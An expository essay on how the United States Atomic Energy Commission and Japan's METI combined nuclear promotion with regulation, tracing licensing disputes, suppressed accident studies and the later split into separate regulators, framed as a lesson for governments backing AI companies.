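# Separating nuclear promotion from regulation in the United States and Japan, and what it implies for state-backed AI

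## How the United States and Japan combined nuclear promotion with regulation

Nuclear power began as a government enterprise, and governments both promoted and regulated it. *Promotion* is government work to help an industry grow, whether through subsidies, research, finance, help with exports or a statutory duty to encourage its use. *Regulation* is government work to limit an industry's hazards by setting rules, granting or refusing licences, inspecting and punishing. From 1954 to 1974, one American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a legal duty to do both. From 2001 to 2012, Japan's reactor regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Each country later gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Comparing the records before and after the split gives some evidence of how much the arrangement matters, both for reactors and for governments that now fund, own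 or champion AI companies while testing or regulating them.

A government can assign promotion and regulation to the same officials, to separate divisions under a single head (*internal separation*), or to separate agencies with separate heads (*organisational separation*). The roles are *combined* whenever one agency or one minister is responsible for both, even if separate divisions carry them out.

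The difference between internal and organisational separation matters when a safety reviewer wants to delay a reactor and a development official wants it finished. Under internal separation, the dispute goes to one person, who has promised both growth and safety and can trade one for the other in private. Under organisational separation, it has to go to a president, a cabinet or a legislature, and outsiders are more likely to hear of it. Even a separate agency can be subject to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

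### Why the American roles started out together

In 1946 the United States had no nuclear industry to regulate. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made peaceful development a goal only "so far as practicable" and put defence first. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), the government owned every reactor and production plant, and the new five-member commission controlled all technical information. The idea of a single all-purpose agency came from an international body that American negotiators had just proposed to develop, produce and control atomic energy. The Soviet Union withheld its support and the plan failed, but Congress kept the combination of roles in the domestic law.

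When the same government owns, operates and oversees the reactors, a separate safety regulator has only a sister agency to regulate. Such a regulator would also have struggled to find staff, because the people who understood reactors worked mostly in the commission's own laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, or for its contractors, and secrecy kept nearly everyone else out. Even the insiders had large gaps in their knowledge. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) lists questions that were still open in the 1950s, including what radiation did to reactor materials, how long steel would last under stress in a reactor, and how water reacted with uranium. Designers and safety reviewers needed the same experiments to answer such questions, which was a fair reason to keep the two groups close together.

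American officials opened nuclear technology to private firms because they feared falling behind Britain and, much worse, the Soviet Union. Walker and Wellock find that forecasts of energy demand showed no immediate need for reactors. In 1953 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries that needed electricity would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won. That December President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the atom could become a great boon to mankind. Besides seeking prestige, he wanted to show that the technology had some constructive use, which the hydrogen bomb had made urgent.

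Congress responded with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which ended the government's monopoly and let private companies own reactors under licence. The Act provided for a programme to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Congress also found that the use of nuclear materials must be regulated "to protect the health and safety of the public". One clause combined these aims by requiring the AEC to encourage participation to the greatest extent consistent with national security and public safety. On paper, safety limited growth, but the AEC had to encourage that growth while also deciding where the limit lay.

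The AEC's third task was to make nuclear weapons. Under the same Act, defence was the programme's "paramount objective", and by Buck's account military work took most of the commission's time and budget for two decades. The offices listed in the Act reflect this order of priorities. Congress required a Division of Military Application under a serving officer, at least one division for developing civilian uses, and an Inspection Division to check compliance. Congress did not require a division for licensing reactors or reviewing their safety, and the commission set up a regulatory staff itself soon after the Act passed.

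The AEC promoted nuclear power through its power demonstration reactor programme, announced in January 1955. The commission offered to do research for power companies in its national laboratories, subsidise their own research, and lend them government-owned nuclear fuel free of charge for seven years. The companies would pay to build the plants, and the AEC would then decide whether each plant was safe enough to license. In 1961 the commission separated the two functions internally. A general manager ran the operating and promotional programmes and a director of regulation ran licensing, but both answered to the same five commissioners.

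Walker and Wellock judge that the AEC's three functions were in many ways inseparable but proved incompatible inside one agency. Both were staff historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, so their account is partly a successor's view of its predecessor. Congress came to a conclusion similar to theirs, and *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that broke up the AEC to October 1974.

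### Who did what in Japan after 2001

Japan at first kept nuclear promotion and regulation further apart than it did later. Under its laws of 1955 and 1957, the prime minister licensed reactors, with the Science and Technology Agency doing much of the work, while the Ministry of International Trade and Industry was responsible for developing nuclear power as a source of energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* traces the change to 1978. After a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu*, parliament created the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) to give safety advice separately from the body that planned nuclear policy. The same reform transferred the licensing of commercial reactors to the trade ministry, which was still responsible for developing nuclear power.

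In September 1999 an accident at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The Science and Technology Agency had licensed the plant without properly assessing its hazards, then failed to notice that the operator was breaking the licence conditions. In January 2001 Japan reorganised its whole central government. Parliament had passed the basic law for this in 1998, before the accident, mainly to cut costs, but several of the reorganisation's measures were meant to strengthen nuclear oversight. The trade ministry became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and a new regulator inside it, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over power reactors and fuel plants. About 90 of NISA's first 260 staff came from the Science and Technology Agency.

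Japan regulated nuclear power from within METI because it divided nuclear oversight among ministries by type of use. METI handled nuclear power as a source of energy, the science ministry handled research reactors, and each wrote and enforced the safety rules for its own field. The Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010) describes this arrangement as it stood shortly before the Fukushima accident.

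| Body | Position | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METI | Ministry under a cabinet minister | Answered for energy supply; its minister held the legal power to license reactors and to order them shut |
| Agency for Natural Resources and Energy | Inside METI | Planned the national energy supply and managed nuclear energy policy |
| NISA | Inside METI, attached to the energy agency | Reviewed designs, inspected plants and prepared technical rules, with about 370 nuclear safety staff, 110 of them at nuclear sites |
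| NSC | Cabinet Office, outside METI | Wrote review guidelines and double-checked NISA's reviews, with five commissioners and about 100 staff |
| Japan Atomic Energy Commission | Cabinet Office, outside METI | Drew up national nuclear policy and gave an opinion on each reactor licence |
| Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) | Electricity company | Operated Fukushima Daiichi and, as licence holder, bore prime responsibility for its safety |

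To build a reactor, a power company applied to the minister of METI. NISA examined the application for safety, the two Cabinet Office commissions reviewed the result, and the minister issued the licence.

As part of the outside review, the NSC held a public hearing near the proposed site and could question licence holders directly. It had less power over NISA, because it could make recommendations through the prime minister but did not itself grant or refuse licences. The law required the other commission to consider, among other things, whether a licence would hinder the planned development of nuclear power, so the licensing procedure itself included a question about promotion. NISA also relied heavily on a technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which shared the inspections and did much of the safety analysis. In the 2010 financial year that body received 20.7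 billion of NISA's 32.55 billion yen.

All of them worked under a national policy of expanding nuclear power. In 2010 Japan had 54 operating reactors, which produced about 29 per cent of its electricity, and the cabinet had endorsed a plan to raise that share to 30 to 40 per cent or more from 2030 onwards. The Government of Japan attributes the policy to scarce natural resources and the two oil crises of the 1970s. These motives differed from the American race for prestige, but they too gave the ministry in charge of licensing a reason to want reactors running.

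### What a meltdown is, and what happened at Fukushima Daiichi

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in metal-clad fuel rods, and water carries the heat away to drive a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power at first and still around half a per cent a day later, which in a large reactor is many megawatts. If pumps stop supplying water, the water left in the vessel boils away and the exposed rods heat up. Their zirconium cladding then reacts with steam, which adds more heat and produces hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel itself melts, which is called a meltdown. Molten fuel can burn through the steel vessel, and radioactive material can escape if the outer containment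 leaks or breaks. But at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, about half the core melted without a major release of dangerous radiation. Much of reactor safety therefore consists of keeping water on the fuel, and power on the pumps and valves, for days after shutdown.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake that the IAEA puts at magnitude 9.0 struck off Japan's eastern coast. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the generators and electrical equipment that units 1 to 4 depended on. Without cooling, the fuel in units 1, 2 and 3 melted over the following days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor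 buildings, and well over 100,000 people left their homes.

Investigators disagreed about whether the tsunami alone caused the loss of cooling. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of the four main Japanese inquiries, found that the cabinet's commission, a private panel and TEPCO all attributed it to the tsunami. Parliament's commission held that the earthquake might already have damaged unit 1. High radiation had kept investigators from inspecting the equipment, and all four inquiries called for more work on site. The disagreement matters for blame because parliament's commission thought the earthquake was more foreseeable than the tsunami. The inquiries broadly agreed that preparation and oversight were weak, though TEPCO's was a partial exception.

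### The international rule on separation

Japan's arrangement had to meet an international standard. Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires each member state to ensure an "effective separation" between its regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It does not require a separate ministry, minister or budget, and it does not define "effective". Members report on their own compliance and discuss one another's reports at meetings no more than three years apart.

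Japan claimed to comply, reporting in September 2010, six months before the accident, that NISA made its decisions without involving METI's energy agency, that NISA's director-general appointed and dismissed its staff, and that the NSC supervised its work from outside. An IAEA team had visited NISA in June 2007 and, according to the government's summary, found a comprehensive legal framework and recommended improvements. A follow-up visit planned for February 2010 did not happen because the government preferred to carry out its own advisers' suggestions first.

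Japan had an arguable case under Article 8 alone, because it had two bodies with separate functions and an outside check. The case is weaker under Article 2, which defines the regulatory body as whichever body has the legal authority to grant licences. In Japan that authority belonged to the minister of METI, and NISA exercised it on the minister's behalf. On a strict reading, the minister held the regulator's powers while also being answerable for energy supply, and separating the divisions below the minister could not change that. This became a common complaint after the accident, and World Nuclear News' *Regulatory shake-up in Japan* described METI's double role as a potential conflict of interest. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a new commission outside METI, replaced NISA.

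### Timeline

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 1946 | United States | President Truman signs the Act that creates the AEC |
| 30 August 1954 | United States | A new Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private firms and gives the AEC both roles |
| December 1955 | Japan | Parliament passes the Atomic Energy Basic Law |
| 1961 | United States | The AEC puts regulation under its own director, still below the same commissioners |
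| July 1966 | Japan | The first commercial nuclear plant, at Tokai, begins operation |
| 11 October 1974 | United States | President Ford signs the law that splits the AEC |
| 19 January 1975 | United States | The NRC takes over regulation; the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) takes the rest |
| 1 October 1977 | United States | ERDA becomes part of the new Department of Energy |
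| October 1978 | Japan | Parliament creates the NSC and moves commercial reactor licensing to the trade ministry |
| 28 March 1979 | United States | Part of the core melts at Three Mile Island |
| 17 June 1994 | International | States adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety |
| 30 September 1999 | Japan | The Tokaimura fuel plant accident kills two workers |
| 6 January 2001 | Japan | METI and NISA begin work |
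| 11 March 2011 | Japan | The earthquake and tsunami disable cooling at Fukushima Daiichi |
| September 2012 | Japan | The NRA replaces NISA and the NSC |

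## How the wish to build reactors affected American licensing

Under the 1954 Act, a power company needed an AEC construction permit before it built a reactor and an AEC operating licence before it loaded the fuel. To get the permit, the company submitted a safety analysis covering the site, the design and the plan of operation. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed the analysis and advised the commissioners, who decided.

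The AEC would grant a construction permit without a finished design if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. The company could leave any remaining questions until it applied to operate the plant.

Officials had a good technical reason to let construction begin before every safety question was answered. Engineers were trying several kinds of reactor, nobody knew which would prove best, and requiring every answer in advance would have stopped builders from using what they learned along the way. Officials also wanted to promote nuclear power. According to Walker and Wellock, they knew the approach was open to dispute but saw no alternative, given the state of the technology and the commitment to develop it fast. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power would be "killed aborning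 by unnecessary regulation".

AEC officials publicly admitted that accidents could happen, and they knew that a serious one could destroy the industry. But they found it easier to assume that researchers would answer the open safety questions than that companies would build reactors, and the two-step licence let them act on that assumption.

### The Power Reactor Development Company case

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 from the centre of Toledo. Most reactors use water or another material to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast breeder does not slow them, and its spare neutrons turn a surrounding blanket of less useful uranium into plutonium, so the reactor makes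 more fuel than it uses. PRDC planned to cool its reactor with liquid sodium, which carries heat well but can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

There was little experience with breeder reactors, and some of it was bad. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the NRC, describes the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho. Tests had shown that under some conditions its reactivity rose as it grew hotter, which pushes the power up further. Designers want reactivity to fall as a reactor heats up, because the reactor then partly controls itself. In November 1955 scientists ran an experiment that they knew might melt the Idaho core. Part of it melted after an operator used a slow shutdown method when the chief scientist wanted a fast one. The AEC was planning a larger experimental breeder but did not expect to run it until 1959, too late to serve as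 a prototype for PRDC.

The ACRS reported on 6 June 1956 that it knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But it found "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that PRDC could run the reactor there without endangering the public, and it doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished on PRDC's schedule. Members disagreed about how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, put his own confidence at about 95 per cent and that of some colleagues as low as 50.

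Brooks worried mainly about the lack of a prototype. He wrote to the committee's secretary that new technologies always surprise their designers, and that many of the surprises are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still affect safety. He also thought the committee should take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the commissioners to decide how much risk the programme's national importance justified. On that view, the AEC was entitled to go ahead despite the committee's doubts, provided it understood them.

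Later that month the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave the impression that the AEC had already decided to grant the permit, though it had not. At a budget hearing on 28 June, Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, accused PRDC of not really intending to build. Strauss replied that the company had spent eight million dollars and would break ground on 8 August, and that he intended to be there. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray, who wanted more money for reactor research, read the ACRS's conclusions into the record.

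Murray also took his concerns to Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress. The AEC had not told the Joint Committee about the report. When Anderson demanded a copy, the AEC sent one with a request that he keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. When Governor G. Mennen Williams of Michigan also asked for a copy, the AEC refused but offered him the public documents and a meeting. Its officials argued that advisers would be less frank if outsiders could read their advice. That was a reasonable argument, but Harold Price, the official in charge of reviewing licence applications, had already given a copy in mid-June to PRDC, the applicant that wanted to build in Williams's state. In October the AEC released the report and conceded that its request for confidentiality had been a mistake.

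Price's staff had recommended the permit. They agreed with the ACRS that the available information could not yet show the reactor would be safe to operate. But PRDC had amended its application in July to promise many of the experiments the committee wanted, and the staff believed that these, together with the AEC's own research, would solve the problems in time.

On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit. Murray voted against, and the fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was too ill to take part. Explaining the majority's reasoning, Commissioner Harold Vance said the AEC was issuing a permit before it was satisfied on safety, which it "ordinarily would not do". But waiting "might delay a very important program", and he thought the chances of resolving every question were very good. At his urging the AEC added the word "conditional" to the permit, to stress that PRDC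 would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor.

Vance's explanation is the clearest evidence in the case that promotion affected a licensing decision, since he gave the programme's timetable as the reason for departing from normal practice. He and his colleagues were under pressure to move quickly. Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build reactors itself because they thought private companies were too slow, and the House had only narrowly rejected their bill the month before. PRDC's application was the first under the AEC's programme of aid to private builders, and a long delay would have strengthened the Democrats' case. But Rogers McCullough, the ACRS's chairman, told his members afterwards that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, so long as the experiments were done, so it would be unfair to say that the commissioners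 simply overruled their safety experts.

### The unions' challenge and the 1966 accident

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. The unions were worried about safety, but they also favoured public power, it was an election year, and Anderson had encouraged them to act. The AEC granted the hearing, its first on the safety of a reactor, but let construction continue.

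The AEC made some effort to be fair. It set up a separate staff for the hearing and declassified all or part of 58 of the 73 documents the unions requested. It also made two serious mistakes. Price warned AEC consultants that testifying voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws, and no atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions. Then, midway through the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give PRDC up to $4.45 million in research, training and other help, and to waive its charges for nuclear fuel for up to five years. The contract was standard and had been under negotiation since before the dispute, but it meant the AEC was judging the safety of a project it had promised to help pay for. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the AEC's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia".

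The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, and the unions went to court. They argued that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. Otherwise, they said, a company would spend millions on construction, and the AEC would then find it very hard to refuse a licence. The AEC answered that PRDC had taken the financial risk knowing that the permit guaranteed nothing. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one.

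A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had plainly intended a step-by-step procedure, in which the AEC needed some assurance of safety before construction but could leave its definitive finding until the company applied to operate. The Act also required the AEC to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation on developmental reactors that would protect the public and national security. Justice William Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant".

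The Court decided only what the law allowed, not whether the reactor was safe. It also had no evidence on whether Douglas was right about momentum, because the AEC had not yet had to decide whether PRDC could operate the reactor. The majority refused to assume that the AEC would abuse its powers when it made that decision. That is a sensible rule for a court, but Congress could reasonably ask how officials were likely to behave under pressure when it designed an agency.

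The AEC did later let the plant operate, under the name Enrico Fermi. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted, though without a dangerous release of radiation. The ACRS's most specific fear had been an unstable reactor, not a blockage, so the accident did not prove the committee right. It fits Brooks's broader warning much better, because a small detail that nobody had expected to matter caused the meltdown. The accident shows that confidence about the known questions was not enough, but not that the 1956 permit was a mistake, since the AEC had ten more years of research and a second licensing decision in between.

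### Accident insurance in exchange for licensing reform

The PRDC dispute also changed the licensing rules, through an insurance bill. Private insurers would insure each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other American industry, but power companies and manufacturers thought this too little for a severe accident. Francis McCune of General Electric told the Joint Committee in 1957 that without federal help his company would stop building the Dresden plant in Illinois.

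The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of federal cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. Anderson did not base the $500 million on any calculation, and chose it largely to avoid giving the industry an unlimited guarantee. Congress could still vote more money after an accident.

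While Congress was considering the bill, the AEC published a study, prepared with help from Brookhaven National Laboratory, of how bad a reactor accident might be. For a fairly small reactor about 30 miles from a large city, the worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the combined cover. The experts thought this extremely unlikely. Those willing to give a number put the yearly chance of a major release from any one reactor at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but the AEC warned in the study that such figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

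The Price-Anderson Act was a subsidy, because the government took on a risk that private insurers would not. It also gave accident victims a better chance of compensation, which is why Walker and Wellock call it regulatory in effect but largely promotional in motive. Representative Chet Holifield, the only member of the Joint Committee to oppose the bill, called it a substantial subsidy. He had also asked whether insurance might encourage companies to build reactors closer to cities.

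Anderson used the AEC's desire for the insurance bill to get reforms that the agency did not want. After the PRDC permit, he had ordered a study of the AEC's licensing, including whether Congress should split the agency in two. He then proposed that the ACRS become a permanent body by law, that its reports on licence applications be public, and that the AEC hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC objected that publicity would make the experts less candid, that the extra work would burden them, and that compulsory hearings would delay licences without making reactors safer. Anderson put the reforms into the bill, and the commissioners accepted them to avoid losing the insurance.

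Holifield wanted to go further and forbid the AEC to license a reactor against the ACRS's advice, but the House voted him down. The commissioners could still approve a plant that their experts doubted, though they could no longer keep those doubts from a governor. It took pressure from outside the agency to get this improvement.

### More reactors than the staff could review

For about a decade after the 1954 Act, the AEC struggled to persuade companies to build reactors, but by the late 1960s it could hardly keep up with their applications. Manufacturers sold four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent, so each employee had more than four times as many cases. The average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more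 than 18 months.

The reactors were also getting much bigger. Companies were ordering plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, and by the time it started up in 1969 the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger ones. The AEC was taking the same risk it had taken with PRDC on a far larger scale, although engineers understood these water-cooled reactors better than fast breeders. If experience with the first big plants revealed a problem, many others would already be under construction. Tests of emergency cooling soon raised the possibility of such a problem.

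The staff required backup equipment and assumed bad conditions when it studied possible accidents, and the AEC informally ruled out reactors in the middle of cities. One power company executive called the licensing process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Such complaints are some evidence that the industry did not control the regulator, though companies can complain about delays even when they get most of what they want. By 1970 the staff had little time for the new duty that Congress was about to give it.

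### Waste heat and the environment

The first big environmental dispute was about the heated water that power plants discharged. Plants took water from rivers, lakes or the sea to cool their steam and usually returned it 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer, which could harm fish and upset the balance of life in the water. Coal plants did this too, but nuclear plants released more heat because they were less efficient. Cooling towers or ponds would largely solve the problem, but power companies did not want to pay for them.

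Members of Congress, other agencies and environmentalists asked the AEC to make its licensees control waste heat. It replied that the 1954 Act let it regulate only radiation hazards. It was right about the law, and the Justice Department and the federal courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed giving it authority over heat, the AEC opposed the proposals unless the same rules applied to coal and oil plants, because it feared putting nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage.

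This concern made some sense, because rules for nuclear plants alone might have pushed companies towards coal plants, which also heated the water and polluted the air as well. But it was a concern about nuclear power's share of the market, and a regulator responsible only for safety would have had less reason to raise it. Congress eventually passed a law that also covered most fossil-fuel plants. By then, many companies had decided that cooling towers were cheaper than lawsuits, delays and a bad reputation.

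Unlike the PRDC case, the dispute over waste heat was about who had to pay for a solution that engineers already had. In 1956 the AEC had accepted responsibility for a danger and assumed that researchers would find a way to deal with it.

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its work. The AEC wrote rules that required as little as it thought the law allowed. It would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments instead of making its own. Its licensing boards would consider environmental questions at hearings only if someone raised them. The AEC also postponed any such review in licensing cases until March 1971, more than a year after the law took effect.

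The AEC had several reasons not to widen its reviews. It believed that nuclear plants did less harm than coal plants in ordinary use, and that other laws already covered radiation and heat. Its staff was "all but overwhelmed" by applications, which the caseload figures support. Above all, according to Walker and Wellock, it feared that wider reviews would cause unjustified delays in licensing. An overworked regulator with no promotional duties might have given most of the same reasons. But for the AEC, delay also meant failing at its other job of promoting nuclear power, and the country's growing demand for electricity made the matter more urgent.

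Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the AEC in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The judges wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". They held that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for opponents to raise environmental issues, but had to consider them itself at every important stage.

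The ruling was severe, but its finding was narrower than its language suggested. As the magazine Resources explained, the judges found that the AEC had examined the environment casually and treated it as secondary, not that it had ignored the subject entirely. That was enough to reopen permits and licences issued before March 1971. Power companies with nearly finished plants feared long delays and wanted the AEC to appeal, but in August, under a new chairman, James Schlesinger, it decided not to.

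## Safety research and unwelcome findings at the Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC's regulatory staff could judge reactors only by existing engineering knowledge, and they controlled very little of the research that added to it. After the internal separation of 1961, the Division of Reactor Development remained responsible for safety experiments, although its main task was to develop new kinds of reactor. The division paid contractors to do the work, much of it in AEC-owned laboratories. Regulators could ask for an experiment, but the division decided whether to pay for it and when to run it.

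### Who held the money and the laboratories

*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to split the AEC, compared the regulators' budget with the money for developing civilian reactors.

| Fiscal year | Civilian reactor development and regulation combined | Regulation alone | Regulation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | $239 million | $9 million | 3.8% |
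| 1970 | $229 million | $12 million | 5.2% |
| 1971 | $232 million | $16 million | 6.9% |
| 1972 | $287 million | $27 million | 9.4% |
| 1973 | $335 million | $45 million | 13.4% |
| 1974 | $386 million | $54 million | 14.0% |

The combined column covers only civilian reactor development and regulation. It leaves out weapons, so regulation took a smaller share of the AEC's whole budget than these percentages suggest. The regulation column leaves out safety research, which the development side paid for, so the AEC spent more than $9 million on safety in 1969. The table is better evidence of who controlled the money than of how much the AEC cared about safety.

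The AEC's regulatory budget grew sixfold in five years, while the number of nuclear plants running, under construction, under review or on order rose from 104 to 247. In 1974 the regulatory division had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees. Its only laboratory, in New Brunswick, New Jersey, was worth $1.7 million, and all the AEC's technical facilities together were worth $9.7 billion. The second figure includes facilities unrelated to reactors, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in reactor research, but regulators who doubted a manufacturer's figures had almost no facilities of their own for checking them. The committee called the division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side.

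### The accident study that the AEC did not publish

In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield asked the AEC to update WASH-740, the 1957 Brookhaven study of a severe reactor accident. Congress would soon have to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson insurance law, which was due to expire in August 1967. According to *Containing the Atom*, a history written for the NRC (Walker 1992), Holifield's offhand question at a hearing created a dilemma for the AEC. A frightening estimate would help opponents of nuclear power, above all the coal industry, but a reassuring one would suggest that power companies could do without federal insurance.

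Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of officials, and a Brookhaven team under Kenneth Downes did the calculations. The 1957 study was based on a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts, while Downes's team assumed one of 1,000. The team also assumed that the core melted, the safety equipment failed and the containment building had a large hole in it, because it could not show that this was impossible. One early estimate was as many as 45,000 deaths, compared with 3,400 in the 1957 study. The team soon decided to leave out casualty figures, which it thought were too uncertain and sure to cause alarm. It estimated the damage at $17 billion, compared with $7 billion in the 1957 study.

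A worst case means little without some idea of its probability, but Brookhaven declined to estimate one from such poor data. A consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, made an estimate from 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. The firm believed the true chance was smaller, but it could not establish a much lower limit from only 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. A risk as high as one in 500 would have been alarming in a country planning dozens of reactors.

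Officials in the Division of Reactor Development wanted Brookhaven to use milder assumptions. Beck suggested publishing a short summary without numbers and a detailed report some months later. He also showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, whose chairman recommended sending Congress only a brief statement. Commissioner John Palfrey objected at first. The AEC was considering reactors in cities while insisting that the industry still needed federal insurance. Palfrey told his colleagues that this amounted to calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear.

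In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that a major accident was less likely than the 1957 study had suggested but could do substantially more damage. The letter gave no figures. Commissioner James Ramey persuaded the editors of the trade journal *Nucleonics* not to write about the new study. David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked for a copy. Palfrey, who had by then accepted the decision, replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". That October Pesonen published an article in *The Nation* accusing the AEC of suppressing the study, and the AEC repeated Palfrey's answer. Congress extended the insurance law for ten years.

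Walker judges that scientists and engineers lost little, because the new study's data were hardly better than the old one's. The public lost more, since industry representatives had seen and discussed drafts that the AEC would not admit existed. Beck, the senior regulator who ran the study, had wanted to publish at least the general results, but he answered to commissioners who feared for the industry's growth, and he eventually helped them hide the work.

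### Why emergency cooling became the last defence

Brookhaven's scientists had imagined containment failing through bad luck, such as someone leaving a door open. Within two years, safety experts worried that a melting core could break containment by itself.

The accident they feared would begin with a break in a large pipe carrying water to the core. Most of the water would rush out, a stage engineers call the blowdown. Even with the reactor shut down, decay heat could then overheat the fuel within seconds or minutes. The emergency core cooling system is designed to put water back on the fuel before it melts. In the pressurised-water reactor that Leeper (1973) described in *Physics Today*, it consisted of tanks called accumulators, which hold a reserve of water, and auxiliary pumps that inject more.

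Experts had expected the containment building of a smaller reactor to hold even if this equipment failed. But larger cores produced more decay heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel and then the concrete floor, an accident engineers called the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be sinking into the earth. The fuel might also react with water and cause a steam explosion.

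The ACRS took up the problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing applications for the Dresden III plant in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. It drafted a letter urging the AEC to improve emergency cooling and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a meltdown if the cooling failed. The commissioners thought the public might misunderstand the letter, so they asked the committee to withhold it and offered to appoint a task force instead. The committee agreed, though some members protested.

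William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory chaired the task force. Six of the other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutes. In October 1967 the task force reported that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, nobody could be certain that the containment would hold. Emergency cooling was therefore the last defence engineers could count on. The task force considered existing systems reliable enough, but Ergen and a minority of the members thought that many of its conclusions were judgements rather than established facts. The regulatory staff also found the task force too optimistic, because the available tests did not adequately show that the systems would work.

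The AEC did publish this report, but its press release did not indicate what the report contained. The AEC also withdrew the report number, which made copies harder to get.

### Money for the breeder and delays to LOFT

The AEC had already planned a large experiment that might settle the question. LOFT, short for Loss-of-Fluid Tests, was to be a small working reactor at the AEC's test station in Idaho, in which researchers would cause a loss of coolant. They originally meant to let the core melt and study the results. In 1967 the AEC changed the main purpose to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent the melting.

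In 1963 officials hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965. By the summer of 1965 they did not expect to run the main test before April 1969. A 1967 plan scheduled the first tests with a nuclear core for 1971, but by early 1970 the estimate had slipped to late 1974. Meanwhile, the AEC was issuing construction permits for dozens of large plants that relied on emergency cooling.

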